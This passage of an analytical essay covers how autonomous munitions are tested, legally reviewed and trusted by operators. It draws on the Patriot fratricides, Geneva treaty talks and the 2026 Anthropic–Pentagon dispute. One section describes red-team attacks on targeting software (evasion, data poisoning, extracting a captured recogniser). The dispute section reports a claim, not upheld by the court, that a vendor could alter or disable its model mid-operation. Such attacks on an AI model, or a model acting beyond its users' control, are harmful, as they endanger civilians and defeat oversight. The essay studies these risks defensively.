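If it rains one night, the commander can no longer rely on the main claim that night, even if nothing was wrong with the tests. Because this claim depends on her and not on the laboratory, she should receive a version of the case short enough to read before a launch.

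The table also shows how quickly doubt adds up. Suppose a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each of the six claims. If the doubts are independent, she should be only about 74 percent sure that all six are true (0.95⁶). However the doubts are related, the figure can't fall below 70 percent. These figures are degrees of belief, which a 299-trial test doesn't supply by itself. A file in which every part looks strong can therefore support a rather weak conclusion, and an official who reads the parts one at a time may not notice.

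The main objection to assurance cases is that the people who want the weapon usually write them. An author who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to find evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers it should have found. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for more than thirty years.

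Thirty years of safe flying had made the Nimrod's safety case seem like a formality. An autonomous weapon won't have that record, but pressure to field it could have the same effect. The best protection is probably to have someone else write the last column. A second team, with access to the test range and some reward for finding problems, would look harder for the white vehicles and the ten ambulances than the team that wrote the case.

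An assurance case can't determine what error rate is acceptable for its main claim, but stating the rate at the top of the document lets everyone who signs it see what was chosen.

### What states have agreed in Geneva

All these procedures are national. States have discussed common rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

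At their review conference in November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form it should take, according to the Turkish news site Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to have "negotiate" in the mandate. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed binding rules. Anews also reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

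The experts had already agreed on the elements of an instrument in September, but the drafts show how hard it was to agree about evidence. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft from December, states "should" carry out legal reviews and should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets. They should also make sure that users understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, through training and through tests that include "realistic simulations". The draft does not specify how many tests are needed, who should run them or what error rate would be too high.

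Critics objected to the word "should". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a few participants wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be obligations. Stop Killer Robots also urged caution about testing based on realistic simulations.

The critics seem to have got the word "must" into the paragraph on legal reviews, but not much more. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye treated that paragraph as one of those that now said "must" in a statement shortly before the report's adoption. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, added that each state would conduct reviews only to the extent of its existing obligations. If other states read the text the same way, it does not require reviews from any state that wasn't already obliged to conduct them.

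The December draft said that states should ensure that users understand a weapon's capabilities and limits. On 3 September, the chair weakened this to ensuring that these *can* be understood, because, he explained, understanding itself is difficult to ensure (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Under the new wording, a weapon could comply if it had a clear manual, even if no operator had read it. Governments can't guarantee what an operator has understood, but they could test operators, as they test drivers and pilots before licensing them.

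The final report also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and design and development. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. The first four terms had been missing from the December draft, and Stop Killer Robots had asked for their return. Two days before the talks ended, Armenia praised the latest draft for its safeguards on reliability.

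Losing "predictability" may matter less than it seems, because the December draft already banned the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and that ban overlaps with much of what "predictability" would add. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair described the final text as still requiring that a weapon's anticipated effects can be understood. Losing "traceability" is probably worse, because a state that wants to know why its munition struck an ambulance needs records from inside the weapon, and engineers have to build in the recorder before the strike.

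During the September session, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran four workshops in which delegates applied the law to realistic scenarios of autonomous weapons in use. The programme that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published for the session describes a compendium of these scenarios. Even without a treaty, test teams from different countries could stage the same scenarios and compare how their lawyers judge the results. This would reveal some of the disagreements that stay hidden when each country conducts its own review.

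They may not be able to compare much else. The December draft encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code or training data. These limits matter most to states that buy their weapons abroad. Article 36 applies to weapons a state acquires as well as those it develops, so the buyer's lawyer has to answer the same question as the maker's. If the seller withholds the training images, she would have to pay for her own tests to discover, for example, that all the ambulances in them were white.

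## Do operators and commanders trust a weapon as much as the evidence warrants?

A munition can pass every review and still hit an ambulance because its commander believed it could do more than its tests had shown. She could also trust a good munition less than its tests warrant and leave it unused.

### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do.

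People tend to over-rely on a machine they trust too much. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, failed to notice that an automated navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. When people trust a machine too little, they tend not to use it, which researchers call disuse. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

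Trusting a weapon less than the evidence warrants can also lead to civilian deaths. A commander who refuses to launch a munition on a dry night, even though it has tested well in those conditions, may shell an enemy tank with artillery instead and kill people in the houses beside the road.

Lee and See argue that trust should change when the machine's ability changes and should differ between its functions, so a single level of trust is not enough, even if it is right on average. A commander might reasonably trust the munition a great deal to recognise a gun turret, less to recognise a painted emblem, and hardly at all to do either in fog.

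Lee and See also distinguish trust based on performance (what the machine has done), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Performance corresponds to reliability-based trust, and process comes closest to values-based trust. Research on personal relationships suggests that trust is less fragile when it rests on understanding someone's motives than on their reliability alone. If the same is true of weapons, trust based on a weapon's values would survive an odd failure better than trust based on its reliability alone. That helps only if the commander understands the weapon correctly. If she wrongly believes that the munition responds to red crosses, sturdy trust will lead her to ignore early warnings of her mistake.

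### Asking people and watching them

In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) count more than 60 questionnaires for measuring trust in automation, robots and computers. Some give a single score, while others divide trust into parts. The Trust of Automated Systems Test, which Heather Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, is one of the shorter questionnaires that divide trust into parts. People rate how far they agree with nine statements, some about whether they understand the system and others about how well it performs. An operator who scores high on performance and low on understanding trusts the system mainly because it seems reliable.

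A questionnaire can't reveal gaps in understanding that operators don't know they have. John Hawley, a U.S. Army psychologist who has worked on the Patriot air and missile defence system since the 1970s, warns that operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know" (Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). An operator may rate her understanding highly only because she hasn't yet been shown a case she can't explain.

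Testers can also watch what people do. Suppose the munition in an exercise reports 100 vehicles it is about to attack, and the operator can call off any of the attacks. Eighty of the vehicles are lawful targets and 20 are not.

| Operator | Attacks called off | Wrong attacks stopped | Lawful attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| B | 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| C | 20 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 |

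Operator A over-relies on the munition. Operators B and C both let 80 percent of the attacks go ahead, which is how often the munition is right, and they might give the same answers on a questionnaire. But B does no better than if she had called off attacks at random, and only C can tell when to distrust the munition. Testers therefore have to count interventions made when the munition is wrong separately from those made when it is right.

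People can have good reasons for relying on a weapon more or less than they say they trust it. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and note that workload, lack of time and self-confidence also affect reliance. An operator who distrusts a munition may still let it attack because she has four other screens to watch. Razin and Alexander cite experiments in which people in a simulated emergency followed robots they had seen make mistakes. Some experiments suggest that people under stress will follow a robot they don't trust.

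People's attitude towards automation can also be a poor guide to how closely they monitor it. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4 percent of a machine's failures, while low scorers noticed 18.7 percent. Razin and Alexander recommend combining questionnaires with measures of behaviour, which seems the minimum needed before deciding that a crew is ready.

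### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented case of misplaced trust in a highly automated weapon is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software relied on an object's flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answered a coded identification signal. The Tornado's transponder didn't answer, most likely because it had lost power without alerting the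 crew. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them.

The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could see little of the wider air picture. They fired to defend themselves. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

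The sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley says they had less than ten seconds, which would make it harder to fault them for not checking. Either way, the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

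*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the second shootdown, on 2 April. Commanders now wanted to check again before any shot, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare. Because the software was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, but the interceptor's seeker detected a U.S. Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft.

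An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't stopped the engagement. Hawley considers this unfair, since the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

More suspicion might have saved the Tornado, because the people who fired on it believed a false label. It would have helped less with the F/A-18, because the officer at headquarters was already being cautious. He needed to know, or remember, how the system would respond to his order. Calibrated trust therefore requires knowing how the machine behaves as well as having the right amount of doubt.

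### Why the crews trusted it

The crews had some reason for their confidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. defense secretary, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But it fired on only 11 objects, so 18 percent of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. Even if a crew was nearly right that the software almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, it could be badly wrong to believe that a missile symbol almost always meant a missile. How often the symbol is right also depends on how many harmless objects there are, as with the munition over a busy road.

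The Defense Science Board concluded that the largely automatic procedures and the training of operators to trust the software suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control.

Patriot's tests before the war included a few live interceptions of aircraft, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths, according to Razin and Alexander. These were far too few to show how often such a rare error occurs. Even so, a series of operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify what it tracked, Hawley reports. Developers didn't fully correct the problem, and crews' training and procedures never covered it. The developers assumed that operators would catch the mistakes, but nobody had tested this.

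Patriot crews trained by practising routines. The Army's own investigators criticised this "rote" training and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited preparation. Hawley says the drills also led crews to think that being good at the routine meant being ready for combat.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This was understandable, but Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get permission when a ballistic missile is incoming. No more missiles came during the war, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done.

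### What officers say they would trust

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the U.S. Army War College, describes two survey experiments in an article for the Modern War Institute. In October 2023, he surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Navy war colleges, from which the American armed forces draw their generals and admirals. Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI-enhanced military technology in a war against a near-equal enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including how the military used it, what it achieved and who oversaw it. The officers rated their trust in each scenario's technology from 1 ("strongly distrust") to 5 ("strongly trust").

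They trusted the technology more when its task was not lethal, when people supervised it and when it rarely misidentified targets. They also trusted it more when it spared civilians, protected friendly forces and contributed to the mission. Their trust fell sharply when the technology acted autonomously in lethal operations such as strikes.

The experiment produced more than 800 ratings, but they are not independent, because each officer gave several. Lushenko also says the sample doesn't represent the armed forces. He assigned the features at random, so comparisons between them are better evidence than the overall level of trust.

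One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from a strike system that left no human to hold accountable. It isn't clear what the figure would measure. If it meant the share of all vehicles that a munition classified correctly, it could reach 95% and the munition could still hit the wrong vehicle in most of its strikes on a busy road.

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets training to become officers, who provided more than 4,000 ratings. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with a system that misidentified targets more often, especially if it contributed the most to the mission. Their trust isn't necessarily poorly calibrated, because a cadet may know the error rate exactly and consider it acceptable. The disagreement is then about how much civilian harm to tolerate. Better test reports would correct a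 false belief about the weapon, but they wouldn't settle that disagreement.

### Can safeguards raise trust without improving the weapon?

The officers also trusted the technology more when its use complied with international law, regardless of how much it contributed to the mission. A lack of oversight lowered their trust even in scenarios where China or Russia was adopting similar technology. Legal safeguards therefore seem to affect trust separately from performance, at least in hypothetical scenarios. The two overlap, though, because a low rate of misidentified targets is also part of complying with the legal principle of distinction.

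A statement in a scenario raised the officers' trust, and real users may react to similar statements without checking them. Razin and Alexander report research in which signalling that an AI system was transparent reassured users, whether or not it actually was. A certificate reading "legally reviewed" could reassure an operator in the same way, even if the reviewer never saw a test with an ambulance.

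Researchers could check this by describing the same munition, with the same error rates, to three groups of officers. The first group would hear nothing about a legal review, the second would hear that the munition had passed one, and the third would also hear that the review had included tests with 299 ambulances. If the second group trusted the munition more than the first did, and as much as the third did, then passing a review would be raising trust without evidence about ambulances. No such experiment seems to have been published.

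### Handlers, shared training and a different way of building weapons

Roff and Danks suggest that armed forces may need all three of their proposed ways to build trust: a specialist handler, training with the whole unit, and a new process for developing and buying weapons. The Patriot missile system was less autonomous than the weapons they have in mind, but its history is probably the closest evidence for how these proposals would work.

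The handler would resemble a soldier who works with a military dog. A dog handler gets to know one animal over years, while a loitering munition destroys itself on its first successful mission. But because munitions with the same software share their faults, the munition's handler could learn from all their flights and from replayed test scenes. She could then warn the commander when conditions were outside the tested range.

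Patriot already had specialist operators, but that alone didn't protect the aircraft. The Army put inexperienced people in key posts, and in 2017 Hawley wrote that operators still didn't stay in their jobs long enough to become truly proficient. Armed forces also can't count on a handler to notice a rare mistake during a long watch, a problem an American general described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The handler's advice before launch is likely to be more useful than her supervision afterwards.

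Roff and Danks suggest that the whole unit could train with the weapon in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. But soldiers could become used to the weapon without learning what governs its behavior. Suppose the munition attacks 2 percent of the ambulances it encounters, and each unit watches it encounter 30 in training. About 55 percent of such units would never see it attack one (0.98³⁰), and they might still feel that they knew the munition well.

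Shared training therefore has to deliberately include failures. Since 2003, the Army has added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley welcomes this, but says similar incidents still occurred in later tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script. Crews may have learned to recognise particular failures without learning how the system produces them.

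Instructors could look for this difference by asking soldiers, before each scene begins, to predict whether the munition will attack. If a crew gets 19 of 20 familiar scenes right but only 10 of 20 new ones, it is doing no better than guessing on the new scenes, where understanding matters most. This would measure values-based trust better than asking the crew how confident it feels.

The proposed development process would let users learn how the weapon decides while engineers can still change it. The Tornado case supports this idea. A crew that knew which cues the software used could have worked out that a friendly aircraft whose transponder wasn't working might look like a missile as it came in to land. Commanders could then have loaded the missing codes or changed the rules for firing beforehand. Either step would have helped even if the crew had only ten seconds to decide.

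*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot shootdowns and other military accidents to the way armed forces acquire systems and develop software. One case is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the navigation software. In its own review, the Navy said that designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on operators who are used to older equipment.

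Razin and Alexander warn that explanations of an AI system can increase operators' workload, and that users often form a general impression of the system instead of checking each explanation. It would help an operator more to know that the munition recognises a red cross on a flat roof but often misses one on a sloping bonnet than to know how its neural network calculates scores.

The case for the development process is strongest because it produces the knowledge that handlers and instructors have to pass on. But it still depends on the organisation that uses the weapon. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and identifies training, processes and policies as influences on over-reliance. RUSI similarly calls organisational trust the most difficult part, and arguably the most critical.

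### What the commander should receive

Razin and Alexander recommend that testers establish a system's limits and that training explain its operating envelope, the stated conditions under which tests have shown how it performs. A commander also needs to know which failures testers found and which conditions they never tested. For the munition over the road, a hypothetical summary of this information might fit on one page.

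| Item | What testers report | What the commander can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Dry nights, over the marked 20 kilometres of road, with this software version | Postpone the launch if rain is likely |
| Main result | No attacks in 299 random encounters with ambulances; upper bound of 1 percent | Estimate how many ambulances will use the road |
| Known failure | Attacked 6 of 20 ambulances with mud over half the emblem | Avoid the days after heavy rain |
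| Never tested | Snow, red crescents, vehicles under camouflage nets | Don't launch where any of these is likely |
| Order that is easy to misread | "Ready" lets the munition attack without asking again | Give the order only when an attack is acceptable |

The untested conditions need their own line because a reader may assume the weapon works well in any condition that isn't mentioned. Patriot's tests, for example, left out features that many friendly aircraft had in the war. The last line follows from the F/A-18 case, in which a cautious officer gave an order that caused a missile to be fired.

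The summary should include good results as well as faults, since listing only warnings could lead a commander to reject the munition on nights when it is the safest choice. The manufacturer shouldn't have the final say on the wording because, as Razin and Alexander observe, vendors have an interest in maximising trust, while testers should try to make it accurate.

Armed forces will want to keep some of this information secret, but the commander and operator have to see the page. If secrecy keeps the known failures from them, they are in much the same position as the Patriot crews.

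Testers should also check whether the page helps commanders judge when to use the munition. They could give commanders 20 planned missions, ten inside the operating envelope and ten outside it, and ask which they would launch. A commander who launched all 20 would be relying on the munition too much, and one who launched none would be rejecting it even where the evidence supports its use. If many commanders made the same mistake, testers would need to rewrite the page or change the training before the munition entered service.

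## Does the evidence still hold once the weapon is used in war?

The commander's page describes how the munition behaved over the roads where testers flew it. By the time she reads it, the season, the enemy's habits or the software may have changed, or someone may have given the munition orders that no tester would have approved.

### When the road changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained and tested a system and those it meets in use. In the mildest case, a condition that testers did examine becomes more common. In the tests recorded on the page, the munition attacked 6 of 20 ambulances (30 percent) with mud over half the emblem. Suppose it attacks 0.2 percent of clean ones. If 2 percent of ambulances are muddy in summer, it attacks 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 30, or about 0.8 percent of all ambulances. If 40 percent are muddy in autumn, it attacks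 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 30, or about 12.1 percent, which is fifteen times the summer rate with no change to its software. Because the testers reported the muddy vehicles separately, the commander's staff can at least predict this increase and keep the munition on the ground until the roads dry.

Nobody can do this calculation for a condition that was never in the tests, such as snow. Accuracy can fall sharply in unfamiliar surroundings. Shaya's radar networks lost about three-quarters of their accuracy in cluttered scenes. A munition that has to choose among four labels instead of 40 might lose much less, but a commander can't know how much until somebody tests it in those surroundings.

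Civilians change their habits too. Trumbull's commander protects school buses by launching at night, when they are empty. If the front moves closer, the town may use the same buses to evacuate families in the dark. The munition still mistakes one bus in ten for an armoured vehicle, as it did in its tests, but launching at night, which made this error rate tolerable, no longer ensures that the buses are empty. If the enemy's tanks have also withdrawn, most of the remaining traffic is protected, so a larger share of the strikes will be wrong. The munition's camera can't detect either change, so someone has to notice that the buses now run at night and tell the commander before she launches.

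The Pentagon partly addresses this problem in its manual on operational testing of AI. It suggests measuring how closely test data match the real operational environment, and it requires a plan for identifying changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that may call for more tests.

### An enemy who studies the weapon

An enemy will look for conditions in which the munition fails and then create them. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys, so an army may park inflatable tanks in a field and let munitions destroy them. The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by feigning protected status, for example by opening fire from a vehicle disguised as an ambulance.

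An enemy usually has little reason to want its own ambulances destroyed. It will mostly try to protect its tanks, and the danger to ambulances then comes from how the munition's owners respond. Suppose enemy crews paint red crosses on their troop carriers. The munition does not attack them, just as in its tests, and they get through. After a month, commanders ask the engineers to make the munition ignore the emblem on any vehicle travelling with tanks. The changed munition could then attack real ambulances, which also travel with tanks to collect the wounded and keep their legal protection however many fakes there are.

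A test against deception probably goes out of date faster than a test in rain, because enemy crews will copy whatever trick worked last week, while rain changes little from year to year. If one munition lands without exploding, enemy engineers may be able to extract its target-recognition software and try thousands of disguises on it, more than the testers did.

The Department of Defense requires testers to attack a weapon's software in several ways during live-fire tests, which examine how lethal the weapon is and how well it survives attack. These methods include interrogation (querying the software to learn how it responds), evasion (deceiving it) and data poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from). A team that plays the enemy for a week may miss weaknesses that a real enemy would find over a year. Testers should record when each test was done, and repeat the tests if the enemy captures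 a munition.

### New software and new missions

Engineers will retrain the recogniser on images of new disguises, which will make it a different recogniser from the one that spared 299 ambulances. The retrained version may detect more disguised tanks but also mistake more lorries for tanks.

Engineers can quickly check an update by running the old and new versions on the same recordings. Suppose they replay 5,000 encounters with ambulances, and the old version attacks 20 of them and the new one 15. A scene-by-scene comparison shows that the new version corrected 14 of the old errors but made 9 new ones. If all nine new errors are attacks on ambulances of one relief organisation, the update has made the munition more dangerous to that organisation, even though it attacks fewer ambulances overall. This check is quick enough to repeat after every change. But the recordings don't contain the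 enemy's latest disguise, and the engineers may have tuned the new version on them, so testers need fresh encounters to support a new upper bound on the error rate.

Under the Department of Defense manual, each programme manager sets the criteria that trigger more testing after a weapon enters service. Managers must judge how sensitive to make these criteria, and the department is pressing for speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on weapons that defend against drones. Under the memo, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. They must reuse one another's test results to speed approvals for commanders who face the same threat, and lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Vincent (2026),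 in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

The rule makes sense for a radio jammer that hasn't changed, since soldiers may die while they wait for a second office to repeat the first one's work. It would be much harder to apply to a munition like the one over the road, because engineers who replace 1 percent of the training images can't tell whether the change is material until they test the result.

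A Pentagon rule on software has a similar gap. Since September 2026, people must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions in the department's software, and teams must record which models and datasets they used to generate or test it (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). Reviewers can read altered code, but nobody can judge a retrained recogniser by reading the millions of numbers that retraining alters.

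The evidence can also stop applying when the task changes, even if the munition and the road stay the same. Suppose the enemy has lost most of its armoured vehicles and now moves troops in pick-up trucks. The commander wants to add pick-ups with machine guns to the target list, and the software already has a label for them. But the testers never measured whether it can tell a machine gun from a ladder on a farmer's truck. A pick-up is a lawful target only because of how the enemy uses it, so the new mission needs a new legal review as well as new test scenes.

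### Giving a tested weapon the wrong orders

People can also misuse a munition that behaves exactly as it did in its tests. An officer who wants to destroy more tanks might lower the recogniser's threshold from 0.95 to 0.80. In the invented test of 1,000 vehicles, that change raised the number of ambulances attacked from 1 to 5 out of 50. The good result at 0.95 is still true, but it doesn't apply to a munition launched with the threshold at 0.80.

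A weapon's use in war can differ from its testing simply because it is set to another mode. Some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. If testers examined such a weapon only with an operator selecting each target, they have no evidence about what it does when it selects targets itself.

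The target list may be wrong before it reaches the munition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. This seems right, because even a perfect test of the munition would not reveal an error in the program that wrote its target list. A list can also be wrong on purpose. A commander might order an attack on every vehicle leaving a besieged town, and a munition that hit those targets accurately would be carrying out a war crime.

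Locked settings deal with the first kind of misuse. The munition can be designed to start only if its software and threshold carry a digital signature from the test authority, and a unit in the field might be allowed to tighten the threshold but not loosen it. Authorisation rules can require two people, one of them a legal adviser, to approve the target list, area and time limit. A log should record who approved what, and the unit has to store its copy elsewhere before launch because the munition destroys itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes proposed legislation that would require ways for operators to intervene and records of target-selection data and logic.

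Command responsibility gives officers a personal reason to use these safeguards. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, commanders must prevent and report breaches by those under their control. They can be responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew of it, or should have known from the information they had, and didn't take the feasible steps to stop it. A log makes it harder for them to claim they had no such information.

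No test of the munition can replace these safeguards, because testers give it an order and then vary the scene. Whether the order is lawful depends on military plans, intelligence and intentions outside the munition. Testers can show that the lock works by repeatedly trying to load unsigned settings, but they can't show that the two officers who hold the keys will refuse to break the law next year.

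The American authorisation rules are changing. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days and to review it every year, CSIS reports. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. Gallego warned against shortening tests or reducing commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the defense secretary must tell Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the change.

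### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, disagreed publicly over who may limit a weapon's use. U.S. defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

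Anthropic's main reason for the limit on weapons was reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also wrote that these weapons need guardrails that don't yet exist, and that the department had not accepted his offer of joint research on reliability. In an email that the court quotes, he said the limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations.

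The department's main reason was that the government, not a supplier, must decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also said Anthropic had told the department that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. A commander could not sensibly depend on a weapon under those terms. The court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policies, and accepted unrebutted evidence that the company couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the department had it.

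The two sides may have meant different things by an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", Common Dreams reported. Under American policy, a person's decision to launch can be enough involvement, even if the weapon then selects its own targets, according to the Congressional Research Service. Parnell's statement therefore doesn't rule out the munition over the road. Amodei objected to weapons that automate the selection and engagement of targets, which would include that munition.

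On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to give way, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a military supply chain risk. The California court ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

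The cases illustrate the difference between constraining a weapon and limiting its use, though neither court had to decide whether Claude could reliably identify a lawful target. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was only a contract, and the company had no technical means to enforce it. The appeals court was more concerned with restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which it considered a way of manipulating the product (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). A trained restriction works even when the user doesn't want it to, so the department has good reason to test for such restrictions before it depends on a model in war. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the department and outside cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model before operational use.

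There is little public evidence on reliability. Amodei's statement gives no error rate. However, the department's manual for operational tests doesn't yet cover generative AI such as Claude, which gives his caution some support. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of April 2026, no such frontier model was publicly known to be part of an autonomous weapon. Permission for "all lawful uses" doesn't settle the question either, because a lawyer needs to know how often a weapon hits the wrong target before she can say which uses are lawful.

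### Keeping the evidence valid

Trumbull notes for the Lieber Institute that the Red Cross wants the law to limit how long autonomous weapons may operate, how large an area they may cover and on what scale armies may use them. It also wants to limit the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature. Such limits reduce the number of difficult encounters and help keep a weapon in conditions like those of its tests.

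Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each hour that something important changes on the road, such as the start of an evacuation. The commander's information then has a 2 percent chance of going out of date during a one-hour search, and a 38 percent chance during a 24-hour search (1 − 0.98²⁴). Her staff can also check 20 kilometres of road more thoroughly than a whole district. A tank remains a military object, but a pick-up that carries a gun one day may carry vegetables the next. The limit on scale matters because munitions with the same software have the same faults. If a commander launches five and examines the strikes before launching more, munitions with a new fault will destroy far fewer ambulances than if she launches 100 at once.

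These limits may keep the munition from attacking a tank that arrives in the second hour. They also depend on what people know before launch. Run-time monitoring, in which software checks during the flight whether conditions still match the tests, can catch some later changes. The monitor might compare the temperature, the height of the sun and the look of the ground with the test records, and make the munition hold fire when they differ too much. The Department of Defense tells testers to support automatic alerts and shut-offs, and ways for a system to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

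In an invented example, 1,000 ambulances pass beneath the munitions over a season, 100 of them in unfamiliar conditions. Without a monitor, the munitions attack 30 percent of those 100 and 0.5 percent of the other 900, or about 35 ambulances. With a monitor that detects 90 percent of the unfamiliar conditions and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the familiar ones, they attack about 7, provided that they attack ambulances no more often in the unfamiliar conditions the monitor misses than in those it catches. Because of the false alarms, they also pass up about 5 percent of the lawful targets they meet in familiar conditions.

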